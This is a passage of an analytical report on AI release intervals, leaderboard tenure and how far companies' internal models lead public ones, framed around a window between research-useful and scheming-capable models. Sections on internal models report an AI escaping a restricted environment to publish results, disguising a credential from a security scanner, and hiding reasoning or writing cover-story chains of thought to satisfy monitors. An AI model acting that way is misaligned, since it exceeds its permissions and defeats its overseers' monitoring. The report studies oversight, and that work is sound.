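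OpenAI and Anthropic have sped up their releases, with intervals in 2026 less than half as long as in 2024. Google's record is too short and uneven to show a trend. Its median interval for 2025 was 56 days, but 238 days passed between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

### Why published counts differ

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counted 67 flagship releases by seven developers between March 2023 and July 2026. The widest count is in Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically generated report that took its list of releases from an existing online tracker of ten developers.

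| Count, in days | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, median | 67 | 42 | 22 | 15 |
| Segreto, seven developers, average | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 (to mid-July) |
| Keenable, ten developers, average | 17.4 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 (to July) |

Much of the difference comes from how many developers each count includes and how minor a release can be and still be counted. OpenAI has 63 of the 223 releases in Keenable's list, which goes back to 2018, but only 16 in the table of main releases, which starts in March 2023. Averages and medians also differ when launches come in clusters. In 2025, the three companies' launches were 28 days apart on average, but the median gap was 22 days.

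*Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (Tunguz, 2026) used Artificial Analysis data to find that major developers have made about 20 releases a month since November 2025, or one every day and a half. Segreto's interval for 2026 is about five times as long, probably because Segreto includes only flagship text and reasoning models and counts a family launched on the same day as one release.

The counts also differ on whether releases are still speeding up. Segreto's industry interval has roughly halved each year since 2024, and extending that trend gives a new frontier model every day by about 2029. But Tunguz found no upward trend in the monthly count, and Keenable's annual count would rise only from 84 releases in 2025 to about 94 in 2026 if the pace of the first seven months holds. Segreto doubts the extrapolation too, because part of the last halving came from companies making a one-time switch from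 rare, large launches to frequent, small updates.

Segreto finds that Anthropic's average interval between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35. These intervals are mostly shorter than those in the table of main releases because Segreto counts more launches. For example, an average of 52 days implies about seven OpenAI releases in 2025, while the table has five.

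SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counts fewer releases than Segreto. It tested a suggestion by the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick that companies whose AI helps build its successors should release models at an increasing rate, and that only Anthropic and OpenAI were doing so. By June 2026 Anthropic was releasing six major models a year and OpenAI five, and both rates had risen. Google, Meta and DeepSeek showed no steady acceleration. Anthropic's rate is equivalent to one release every 61 days, twice Segreto's interval for the company.

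The evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI sped up their releases is fairly convincing, because the change appears under several counting rules. The evidence about other developers is weaker. SwiftAlerts describes a sprint by Google in the second quarter of 2026, whereas Segreto reports that Google's release interval widened that year. Both write that Meta had released no frontier model since Llama 4 in April 2025, but Epoch AI's data include Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026 and which scored 154.6, half a point below Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

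### How long a model stays on top

The figure of seven weeks comes from Epoch AI, which tracked which model had the highest ECI score on each day. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Another 17 models had led by June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, o1 led the longest, at 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports the same analysis, so it adds no independent evidence.

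Other rankings give similar figures. *The AI Colander* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that a frontier model stays at the top for about 41 days. AIgazine reports an average of about 35 days, citing an analysis by LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

Sources agree more closely on these numbers than on which model was best. Willison writes that most practitioners considered Claude Opus 4.5 the best model for about two months from late November 2025. But it never led Epoch AI's index, where it scored 149.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, released six days earlier, scored 153.4. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, Opus 4.8 topped one leading ranking for about a week, but at the time it was three points behind GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch AI's index.

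Epoch AI also counts even the smallest increase as a change of leader. In this dataset, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Fable 5 scores 161.0, so GPT-5.5 Pro was still in the lead when the analysis ended in June. But in the data behind Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year, Fable 5 has the highest score, and GPT-5.5 Pro led for only 47 days. Each score has an uncertainty range more than 11 points wide, so a difference of 0.3 points is too small to show which model was better.

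Leads are short partly because several companies' models perform similarly. Stanford HAI (2026) found that the top models of Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of each other in March 2026 on Elo, a rating system from chess. The actual spread was 22 points, which means voters would prefer the first model to the fourth about 53% of the time. With margins this small, a minor update can put a company in the lead. By July, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), six companies had a model above 50 on its index, on which the leader scored 60. For most of the time since late 2022, only one or two companies had been at the top at once.

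### Why shorter intervals need not mean faster progress

The industry interval shrinks whenever another company starts releasing models. If three companies each release a model every 45 days, and their launches are evenly spread, a new model appears every 15 days. With nine companies, one appears every 5 days, even though no company is releasing models faster. Segreto accepts that most of the drop in the industry interval comes from this effect.

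Intervals within one company avoid the problem, but a company can also divide the same progress into smaller steps. Its rate of progress is

r = g / T

where g is the average step between releases and T the average interval. If a company halves both, it releases twice as many models and improves no faster. The table below applies this to Epoch AI's scores and the launch dates above.

| Stretch | Average interval | Average step | Points a year |
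|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 to GPT-5 | 82 days | 2.4 | 10.8 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 52 days | 1.7 | 12.2 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 | 68 days | 1.9 | 10.4 |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 to Fable 5 | 49 days | 2.8 | 21.1 |

OpenAI released models 58% more often in the later stretch, but its scores rose only about 12% faster. Anthropic released models about 39% more often, and its scores rose twice as fast as before. Anthropic's scores therefore accelerated more, even though its release rate increased less. The scores are uncertain by several points, so OpenAI's may not have accelerated. Anthropic's doubling depends heavily on the score of Fable 5, but it agrees with the rough doubling that METR found on Anthropic's internal index.

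The improvement from one release to the next also varies a lot within one company's series. The Decoder's *Anthropic ships Claude Opus 4.8 as a "modest but tangible improvement"* reports that Anthropic called Opus 4.8 "modest but tangible". The model scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, up from 64.3% for Opus 4.7. The improvement from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 was much larger. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a rise from 32.4% to 49.1% on another coding test and from 17.9% to 41.3% on a test of remote freelance work.

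Some releases involve no new model. OpenAI states that o3-pro uses the same underlying model as o3 but thinks for longer. Epoch AI still counts o3-pro as a new leader, with 58 days at the top. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are also one model, sold with different safeguards. Longer thinking or weaker safeguards can change what a model is able to do, so evaluators may want to test each version. But the number of versions a company sells is a poor measure of how fast it is training better models.

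Commercial considerations also affect launch dates. Anthropic presented Opus 5 as nearly as intelligent as Fable 5 at half the price, so that launch made existing capabilities cheaper without raising the company's highest level of capability. Anthropic and OpenAI launched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day. Opus 4.1 came out two days before GPT-5, and Fable 5.1 two days before GPT-6 Astra. With so many launches, some of this timing could be chance, but companies have obvious reasons to respond to a rival's new model.

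SwiftAlerts acknowledges that funding, management or a decision to release more often could explain its results as well as self-improving AI could. Release dates fit Mollick's suggestion, but they would probably look much the same without self-improvement, so the evidence for the suggestion has to come from measured capabilities and from what companies know about their own research.

Large improvements are much rarer than releases. Tunguz found that the record score on the Artificial Analysis index rose by three points or more about once every 3.5 months, while about 20 models came out each month, or about 70 releases for each large improvement. Keenable's report, which uses a different index, finds that the average gap between record-setting models fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026. The total number of releases did not fall over the last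 seven months of that period, so a smaller share of them set records.

### When companies hold releases back

Capability can also rise inside a company while its public releases continue at their usual pace. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic strictly limited access to Claude Mythos Preview from its launch in early April 2026. Most people could not use a model of that class until Fable 5 came out on 9 June. In between, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 42 days apart, close to its median interval for the year, so the release dates did not show that the company had a stronger model.

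OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after finding that the model's hacking ability might reach the "critical" level in the company's safety framework. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI then released the model to selected organisations first. Astra arrived 56 days after GPT-5.6 Sol, which matches OpenAI's median interval for 2026, so the release dates don't show this delay either.

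Developers can also publish a model's test scores long before anyone outside can use it. Epoch AI dates the publication of o3 to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025, 117 days later. A released model may also become unavailable. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after launch, and restored it on 1 July. Outsiders could not test it for those 19 days, but its place in the release table is unchanged.

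### How precisely releases can date a threshold

Outsiders can use public releases to estimate when a company's models crossed a capability threshold. If one release is below the threshold and the next is above it, the crossing happened between them. With releases T days apart, a guess at the midpoint is wrong by at most T/2. The window begins and ends with a crossing, so an estimate of its length can be wrong by up to T in either direction.

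Suppose a company's best model passes the usefulness threshold on 1 March and the scheming threshold on 1 August, so the window lasts five months. Each release is the best model the company has at the time, and outsiders can tell without error which thresholds it has passed. We can compare two release schedules that both start on 1 January, one with a release every six months and the other with a release every six weeks.

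| | Every six months | Every six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness threshold crossed between | 1 January and 1 July | 12 February and 26 March |
| Scheming threshold crossed between | 1 July and 1 January | 30 July and 10 September |
| Possible length of the window | 0 to 12 months | 4.1 to 6.9 months |
| Public models inside the window | 1 | 4 |

Outsiders can't tell whether the window lasted a few days or nearly a year if releases are six months apart and only one model falls within it. If releases are six weeks apart and four models fall within it, they know it lasted at least four months, and they have more models to study.

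The difference is larger for a short window. If the window lasts two months and could start at any time, a company on a six-month schedule has a two-thirds chance of releasing nothing during it, and outsiders might conclude that there had never been a window. A company releasing every six weeks would always release at least one model during the window.

These calculations assume perfect tests. At 14 ECI points a year, models released six weeks apart differ by about 1.6 points, much less than the uncertainty in their scores. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 came out 49 days apart and scored 156.2 and 158.6, but their uncertainty ranges mostly overlap. An error of three points corresponds to about 2.6 months of progress. Releasing models every two weeks instead of every six would therefore do little to help evaluators date a threshold unless they had more precise tests of the relevant abilities.

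Outsiders can use releases from the whole industry to date the usefulness threshold to within a few weeks, because any company's model can be evidence that AI has become useful for research. The scheming threshold depends on each company's oversight, so that company's own releases are the better guide. These come six to eight weeks apart at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Disagreement about what counts as substantially useful creates far more uncertainty about when Anthropic crossed the usefulness threshold than the time between releases does. If Opus 4.6 was its first useful model, its public releases place the crossing in the 73 days after Opus 4.5. If Opus 5.5 was the first, they place it within about four weeks after Fable 5.1. The two candidates came out more than seven months apart.

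## How far internal models run ahead of public ones

AI companies' staff can use a model weeks or months before the public can. A developer could therefore pass the usefulness threshold, or even the scheming threshold, while its public models are still below it, so public release dates don't show when the window opens or closes. Anthropic has published the best data on this internal lead. In November 2026, its strongest internal model scored 6.9 AECI points higher than its best public one, equivalent to roughly two to three and a half months of progress. Under some of the assumptions used earlier, the whole window would last no longer than that.

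### What counts as internal lead

A new model can go through four stages. The developer finishes training it, staff start using it for real work, selected partners get access, and finally anyone can use it. Developers sometimes skip a stage, and some models never leave the company.

Internal lead is the distance between the best model that staff use for real work and the best model that anyone can use. If I(t) is the score of the first at time t and P(t) the score of the second, then

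lead in points = I(t) − P(t)

The lead in months compares the dates on which the two groups of models reached the same score, c:

lead in months = (date a public model first scored c) − (date an internally deployed model first scored c)

An internal model's lead in points can grow while its lead in months stays the same. Suppose a company always releases its models three months after staff start using them. If its models start improving twice as fast, the lead in points doubles, but the lead in time is still three months. A growing lead in points therefore doesn't prove that a company is holding its models back for longer.

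A finished model that nobody uses adds nothing to the lead, because it isn't speeding up any research. It could still matter for when the window closes, since a model that can scheme might deceive its testers before anyone gives it real work.

Partner access is harder to classify. Anyone can use Fable, but organisations must apply for Mythos, which is the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The leads below end at general release, so a Mythos model counts as public only once the matching Fable model is out.

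People also disagree about what counts as internal deployment, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) discusses. The definition can move the start date by weeks or months. If safety testing counts, internal deployment begins almost as soon as training ends, but if only real work counts, it begins later, and outsiders depend on the company to tell them when. Real work is the better test for the usefulness threshold, but few companies publish that date, and most known cases start from some other event.

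### Known cases before the summer of 2026

OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, about seven months later. Staff can't have had seven months of full use from it, because the company still had to turn the base model into a finished one during that time. But their lead in ability was large. GPT-4's pretraining loss was about 0.08 below GPT-3.5's, almost three times the gap between OpenAI's internal and public models in November 2026. Anthropic also had a model from 2022 that it never released, according to METR's assessment of the company, as reported in 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026).

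Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the public faster. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that the company had trained it nine to twelve months earlier, or between about February and April 2024. Anthropic released it on 20 June 2024, between two and five months later. This delay is also measured from training, and nobody has said when staff began to rely on the model.

Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it in early April 2026, so they were using it by late February. Selected partners got access in April. The general public got Fable 5, which has the same pretraining loss, on 9 June. A commenter on Lifland's post takes the matching losses as confirmation that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 came from the same pretraining run. Counting from first internal use to the release of Fable 5, staff were about 15 weeks ahead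 of the general public.

The 15 weeks may be slightly too long, because *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview from the one Anthropic launched, and staff may have spent part of the first six weeks with a weaker model. Either way, dating the usefulness threshold by internal use rather than by announcements makes the start of the window depend less on which model is counted as Anthropic's first useful one. The two early candidates are Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was announced two months after Opus 4.6, but staff had it within about three weeks of Opus 4.6's release.

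In the same months, OpenAI had an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. In May it announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reports that when a limited group of staff used the model, it kept looking for ways around restrictions that had made earlier models give up. After several incidents, OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. It restored limited access some weeks before the July post.

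OpenAI gives no date for the start of internal use or for the pause. The model was at least two months old when the post came out, and OpenAI had not yet publicly released it under any name it disclosed. The pause also shows that a company's internal lead can shrink without a public release, because while nobody could use the model, OpenAI's best internally deployed model was whichever one staff used instead.

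In one incident, the model was working on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on an internal channel, but it found a way out of its restricted environment and published them. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later records built on it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, a competitor's public model. The OpenAI model had therefore advanced public research before the public could use it.

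In another incident, the model disguised a login credential so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it. The model disclosed this in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, so this was not scheming. But the incident shows that an internal model could get past some of its developer's controls before outsiders could test it.

| Model | Clock starts | Clock stops | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
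| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, August 2022 | General release, 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training, about February to April 2024 | General release, 20 June 2024 | 2 to 5 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, by late February 2026 | Announcement, early April 2026 | At least 6 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, by late February 2026 | General release of Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | About 15 weeks |
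| OpenAI's long-running model | First announced result, May 2026 | Still unreleased on 20 July 2026 | At least 2 months |

These delays don't form a trend because they start at different stages of development. GPT-4's would be shorter if measured from the start of internal use, and Mythos Preview's would be longer if measured from the end of pretraining.

### Anthropic's unreleased models

The evidence gets much better from August 2026, when Anthropic began to publish facts about unreleased models. According to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's August Risk Report disclosed a "Model 2" that was better than Claude Mythos 5. METR's assessment in November added a Model 3 and a Model 4. According to 新智元, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

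Kaplan's charts in December showed scores for three internal models, which Anthropic dates to August, September and November. The figures below come from 机器之心's account of the charts.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (best public model) | 9 November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

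Kaplan writes in the caption that the internal model with the lowest loss is the strongest Anthropic currently deploys internally. The November model's 6.9-point lead is therefore an internal lead in the strict sense. Anthropic has not said when staff started using the August and September models or what they used them for.

Reports disagree on Fable 5.2's release date, but Anthropic's own announcement confirms that it was 9 November. The best public model at the end of September was therefore Opus 5.5, and Anthropic's best model was 4.4 points ahead of it. If Fable 5.2 had come out in September, the lead would have been only 2.4 points.

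### From 6.9 points to months

Anthropic's public models have improved by about 2 AECI points a month and its internal models by about 3.5. A lead of 6.9 points therefore equals about three and a half months of progress at the public rate, or two months at the internal rate.

The internal rate suggests that Anthropic's internal models were as good as Fable 5.2 about two months ago. The public rate suggests that outsiders will wait three and a half months from 9 November, until late February 2027, for a model as good as the November one. A commenter on Lifland's post also gets three and a half months, using 2 points a month, and thinks Anthropic's public models usually trail its internal ones by two or three months.

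The two estimates differ because internal models have recently improved faster than public ones, by about 1.5 points a month. That can't go on for long unless Anthropic waits longer and longer to release its models. At this rate, the lead would grow by another 18 points in a year, more than the 16.4 points separating Fable 5 from the November model.

The internal rate is also the less certain of the two. It could be anywhere from 2.6 to 5.2 points a month, which would put the lead between 1.3 and 2.7 months.

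Anthropic's September model was already better than Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November. If staff had the September model at some point in September, they were roughly six to ten weeks ahead of the public. But if it is the model METR calls Model 4, its training may have ended as late as October, and their lead could have been under two weeks.

The next releases will test the forecast of late February. Anthropic has recently launched a main model about every six weeks, so it could release the November model itself before the end of December. The public would then have that model, although staff may have a better one by then.

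### How the lead rises and falls

The lead of 6.9 points holds only for one moment, because a company's lead grows when its staff get a new model and shrinks when the public gets one. The table below assumes that staff were using each internal model by the end of the month Anthropic gives for it. The score for Opus 5 is estimated from Lifland's remark that the step from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 was about as large as the step from Fable 5.2 to the November model.

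| Date in 2026 | Best internal score | Best public model | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August | 175.8 | Opus 5 (about 170.5) | About 5.3 |
| 1 September | 175.8 | Fable 5.1 (174.6) | 1.2 |
| 30 September | 181.8 | Opus 5.5 (177.4) | 4.4 |
| 30 November | 186.3 | Fable 5.2 (179.4) | 6.9 |

The release of Fable 5.1 immediately cut the lead by about three quarters. By the end of the month the lead was back above 4 points, even though Anthropic had also released Opus 5.5 by then. Anyone who measured the lead only on 1 September would have concluded that Anthropic's internal models were barely ahead of its public ones.

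Four dates are too few to show whether the lead is growing. The last figure is the highest, but it is for a date three weeks after a release, while the lowest is for a release day.

### How the scores depend on the tests

Anthropic's scores for the same model vary between documents. Mythos 5.2 scores 177.12 in its system card, about 2.3 points less than Fable 5.2 scores in Kaplan's chart, although the two share one underlying model. Fable's extra safeguards could only lower its score, so the difference must come from the method. The commenter who estimated a lead of three and a half months suggests that Anthropic changed how it weights the tests.

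To calculate the lead, both scores have to come from the same version of the index. Subtracting 177.12 from the November model's 186.3 would mix two versions and give a lead of 9.2 points, which is a third too large. Scores can change between versions. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that Anthropic scored Opus 4.8 on 11 evaluations instead of the usual 25, and that the scores of all the other models also moved slightly.

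Leads between models change less from one version of the scores to another than the scores themselves do. 新智元 reports scores from METR's assessment of 178.6 for Model 4 and 174.5 for Opus 5.5, a lead of 4.1 points. Kaplan's chart puts Opus 5.5 at 177.4, almost 3 points higher, and the September model 4.4 points above that. If the September model is Model 4, as the similar leads suggest, the change of version shifted both scores by about 3 points but the lead by only 0.3.

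Random error adds separate uncertainty to the lead. If each score could independently be off by 2 points in either direction, the error in the lead would be about 2.8 points (the square root of 2² + 2²). A measured lead of 6.9 points could then be anything from about 4 to 10 points, or two to five months at 2 points a month.

Anthropic tested both the November model and Fable 5.2 in their best internal configuration. This makes the comparison fair, but customers may not get the same configuration, so the practical gap between what Anthropic's staff and its customers can do may be wider than 6.9 points.

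### OpenAI's lead in pretraining loss

The only public measure of OpenAI's internal lead is loss. The unreleased model on Pachocki's chart has a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's best public model. Mowshowitz describes this gap as coming on top of the huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. The gap is about a fifth as large as that leap.

The lead of 0.029 equals 2.2 months of progress at the rate Cotra and Denain found for 2026. They left the unreleased model out of their trend line, so it did not affect that rate. At OpenAI's average rate since GPT-4o, the same lead would equal about six months. The faster 2026 rate makes more sense if OpenAI's recent progress continues, and at that rate a public model would reach a loss of 0.732 in late January 2027.

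This may not be an internal lead in the strict sense, because a base model may still need weeks or months of reinforcement learning before anyone can work with it. According to Raschka's caption, OpenAI's chart places models by release or evaluation date, and an evaluation date doesn't show that staff were using the model. Anthropic also had no capability score for the model, according to 机器之心.

A model's loss can improve before its finished ability does. Anthropic's August model had a loss of 0.238, practically the same as Fable 5.2's, but scored 3.6 AECI points lower.

 

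The August model dates from 31 August at the latest, ten weeks before Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November. A base model as good as Fable 5.2's therefore existed at least ten weeks before the public could use one, although the finished ability arrived later.

The lead estimated from Anthropic's loss also depends on the rate used. The November model's loss is 0.012 below Fable 5.2's, and 机器之心 points out that a drop of that size took Anthropic almost a year, from mid-2024 to mid-2025. At Anthropic's pace since April 2026, the same drop takes a little over three months. This is close to the estimate from AECI scores at the public rate, although the two measures share no tests.

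Google has published no comparable figures. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hesitated before releasing its own, because they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

### Whether the best research models will stay internal

In an interview study of AI researchers, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to use models capable of AI research only internally. If they are right, internal models' lead over public ones, now measured in months, will become open-ended.

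In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have sold models that speed up their own research, usually within a few months of building them. Fable 5 came about 15 weeks after Mythos Preview. Customers pay for the same coding and research skills that make these models useful to their developers, so a company that withheld its models would lose that revenue to its rivals.

On the other hand, METR still listed Models 2, 3 and 4 as unreleased in November. They may have stayed internal because better models overtook them, not because Anthropic decided to keep them secret. When a better model arrives every month or two, a company may have little reason to prepare the previous one for the public. Outsiders may later get a more capable model, but they never get to test the earlier one that the company used internally.

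## How much of the window outsiders can see

Suppose the first useful model appears inside a company at time t_U and the company releases it L months later. The window has already been open for L months by then. If it lasts W months in all, the visible window is

V = max(0, W − L)

Outsiders also need time to test a new model before they know what it can do or how far to trust it. If independent testing takes E months, then

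V = max(0, W − L − E)

The table uses L = 2, the low end of the estimates for Anthropic's lead in November, and E = 1.

| Window (W) | Left after release | Left after testing |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 22 months | 21 months |
| 6 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 2 months | 0 | 0 |

The same three months take up an eighth of the longest window, half of the middle one and all of the shortest. In the two-month case, the public gets its first useful model the same day a model capable of scheming appears inside the company.

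With E = 3, outsiders would have only one month of a six-month window, which may be too little time for testing. METR published its assessment twelve weeks after its first day at Anthropic, although it was studying the whole company and not just one model.

With a two-month internal lead and a month of testing, outsiders would see none of a window with a 3-point gap at any current rate of progress, based on the window lengths estimated earlier. They would see about seven months of a window with a 12-point gap at the industry's rate on the public index, but less than two weeks at the rate of Anthropic's unreleased models.

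The formula assumes that the public gets the first useful model, or an equivalent, while the window is still open. Anthropic's 2026 releases may not have fit that assumption. If Claude Mythos Preview was the first useful model and Mythos 5 the first that could scheme, outsiders got both kinds at once when Fable 5 was released in June. In that case, V was zero, unless Opus 4.7 or 4.8, released between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, had already passed the usefulness threshold.

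### Believing the window is open after it has closed

Outsiders also learn late that the window has closed, because they don't find out that a company has built a model capable of scheming until they can test it or hear about its abilities.

Suppose the company in the six-month example starts using its first useful model on 1 January. It releases the model on 1 March, and outsiders finish testing it on 1 April. On 1 July the company has a model past the scheming threshold, which it releases on 1 September. Outsiders finish testing that model on 1 October.

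Suppose the real window runs from 1 January to 1 July, but outsiders think it runs from 1 April to 1 October. They have the length right but are three months late at both ends, so the real window is already closed during the second half of the one they see. If the window lasted only two months, with the same delay, it would close a month before outsiders thought it had opened.

Outsiders also overestimate the window's length if the company holds back the first model that can scheme for longer than the first useful one. If it releases the useful model after two months and the one that can scheme after six, a six-month window looks ten months long. If it never releases the model that can scheme, the window seems to stay open until outsiders learn about that model some other way.

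The outsiders' own experiments are still reliable on 1 July, because the public model they are using can't scheme, even though a stronger one elsewhere can. But they misjudge how far to trust work coming out of the company and how much time is left to prepare. A government might think it had three more months to write rules when it had no time left.

Outsiders can learn about a model soon after it is trained, though they may never be able to test it. Anthropic disclosed its "Model 2" on 14 August, two to six weeks after finishing its training. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used the model heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, and that Anthropic had no plans to release it.

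But outsiders can infer little about whether a model can scheme from the news that it exists. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that on 8 September, five days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revealed that a stronger unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The public therefore knew that the model was very good at mathematics ten weeks before OpenAI released its next flagship, but had no information about the model's ability to get around oversight.

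The most relevant news so far came from unnamed employees. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies. Some of them said the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning entirely or written a "cover story" chain of thought to satisfy monitors. If that is accurate, it bears directly on the scheming threshold, and outsiders heard it from a reporter before they could test the models. The window may still be open, because researchers evidently caught the behaviour. One researcher also told Mills that models would be able to trick their developers if companies kept making them much smarter, which implies that they can't reliably do so yet.

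The company itself may also be late to notice that a model has passed the scheming threshold. Such a model can, by definition, deceive its overseers, so staff might work with it for weeks before any test reveals what it can do. Outsiders can't learn of the capability through disclosure rules during that time, because the company doesn't yet know about it.

### Why a constant lead hides more when progress speeds up

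When progress speeds up, a lead that stays the same in months grows in index points, and it also takes up more of the window. Since W = D/r, the share of the window that passes before outsiders get the first useful model is

L / W = r × L / D

so doubling the rate of progress doubles the hidden share, up to the whole window. With a gap of 12 AECI points and progress of 2 points a month, a two-month lead hides a third of a six-month window. At 4 points a month the window lasts three months and the same lead hides two thirds of it. A month of testing takes the rest.

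*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) gives a worked example of such a speedup. It starts from an estimate that better algorithms make training 3 times as efficient each year, then supposes that a company automates part of its research with an internal AI system and raises the yearly improvement to 9 times. Because 9^0.5 = 3, the company would make a year's progress at the earlier rate in six months.

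Going from a threefold to a ninefold improvement a year doubles the pace of progress, because two successive threefold improvements make a ninefold one. Stix and colleagues describe this as tripling the rate, because 9 is three times 3. Tripling it would mean a 27-fold improvement a year, and a year of progress at the original pace would then take four months.

In this example, a company that releases its models two months late hides a 20% efficiency improvement at the old pace and a 44% improvement at the new one. Outsiders who watch only the delay would see nothing unusual, because it is still two months. Progress does seem to have sped up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) dates a drastic acceleration to roughly the summer of 2026.

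The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the lead in months to grow as well. To release a model, a company must build filters against misuse, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners, deal with lawyers and train the model for tasks such as designing slides, none of which is necessary for its own research. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that this work will hold a company back more as the race to build better AI speeds up. His account of the incentives is plausible, but the known release delays don't yet show a trend.

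### What each group loses

The lead doesn't shorten the window for the developer's own safety staff. They can start work at t_U and have all W months, minus the time they spend on testing. They may also have better tools than outsiders ever get. Stix and colleagues point out that companies do research with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request and aren't available to the public.

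This assumes that the safety staff have access. Stix and colleagues describe three possible groups of users: the whole company, selected teams, or a handful of leaders. Safety researchers at the company who don't have access also have to subtract a lead from their window.

How much the field loses depends on how much safety research happens outside the companies. Suppose half of all safety researchers work outside, the window lasts six months and outsiders see three of them. The field then gets three quarters of the researcher time it would have had if everyone started at t_U. If nearly all the relevant work happens inside, the field loses little research time, but fewer independent people check the results.

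Early access for selected partners recovers only part of the window for outsiders. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to companies including Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase before the general public had it. According to the trade newsletter IoT For All, the project included $100 million in usage credits and aimed to find and patch software flaws. That work is valuable, but looking for software flaws doesn't test whether the model hides its reasoning.

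Evaluators can get access earlier than other outsiders. Anthropic announced in September that it would give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and they have since started work, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). For them L could be close to zero. But they can't freely share what they learn, as METR found when Anthropic removed most of its best evidence from the published assessment. The public then has a conclusion about the window but can't check the reasoning behind it.

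Evaluators without such access can run out of time. The UK AI Security Institute could not verify that the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked before OpenAI released the model in April. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* concludes that the public had to rely on OpenAI's word.

A test of the public model may also give the wrong result for the internal one, even if the two are the same underlying model. Stix and colleagues expect internal versions to have fewer restrictions and more permissions, perhaps including permission to change training code or the tools that monitor them. They inferred this from companies' incentives, since companies had published almost nothing about internal use. The scheming threshold depends on oversight, so a model with such permissions could be past it inside the company even if it is below it when customers use it.

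Governments lose warning time when they can't see AI progress inside companies. Stix and colleagues worry most about fast progress that comes from software alone. Unlike a new data centre, a better algorithm isn't visible from outside, so a company's capabilities could advance quickly without officials noticing. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, say policymakers are acting without the information they need and recommend that the US government start its voluntary evaluations earlier in development.

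By mid-2026, the US government could see more of the window. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos. In June it asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), so officials evidently knew about that model before its release. But both requests concerned who outside the company could use a model, and neither restricted what the company's own staff did with it. The main worry seems to have been cyberattacks.

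### The dispute over delaying release

If a company delays a model's public release but keeps using it internally, L grows and the visible window shrinks. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, objected to such delays in late June 2026, when Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for four months. *Beware delaying public deployment* recommends that companies delay public release only if they also slow development and internal use.

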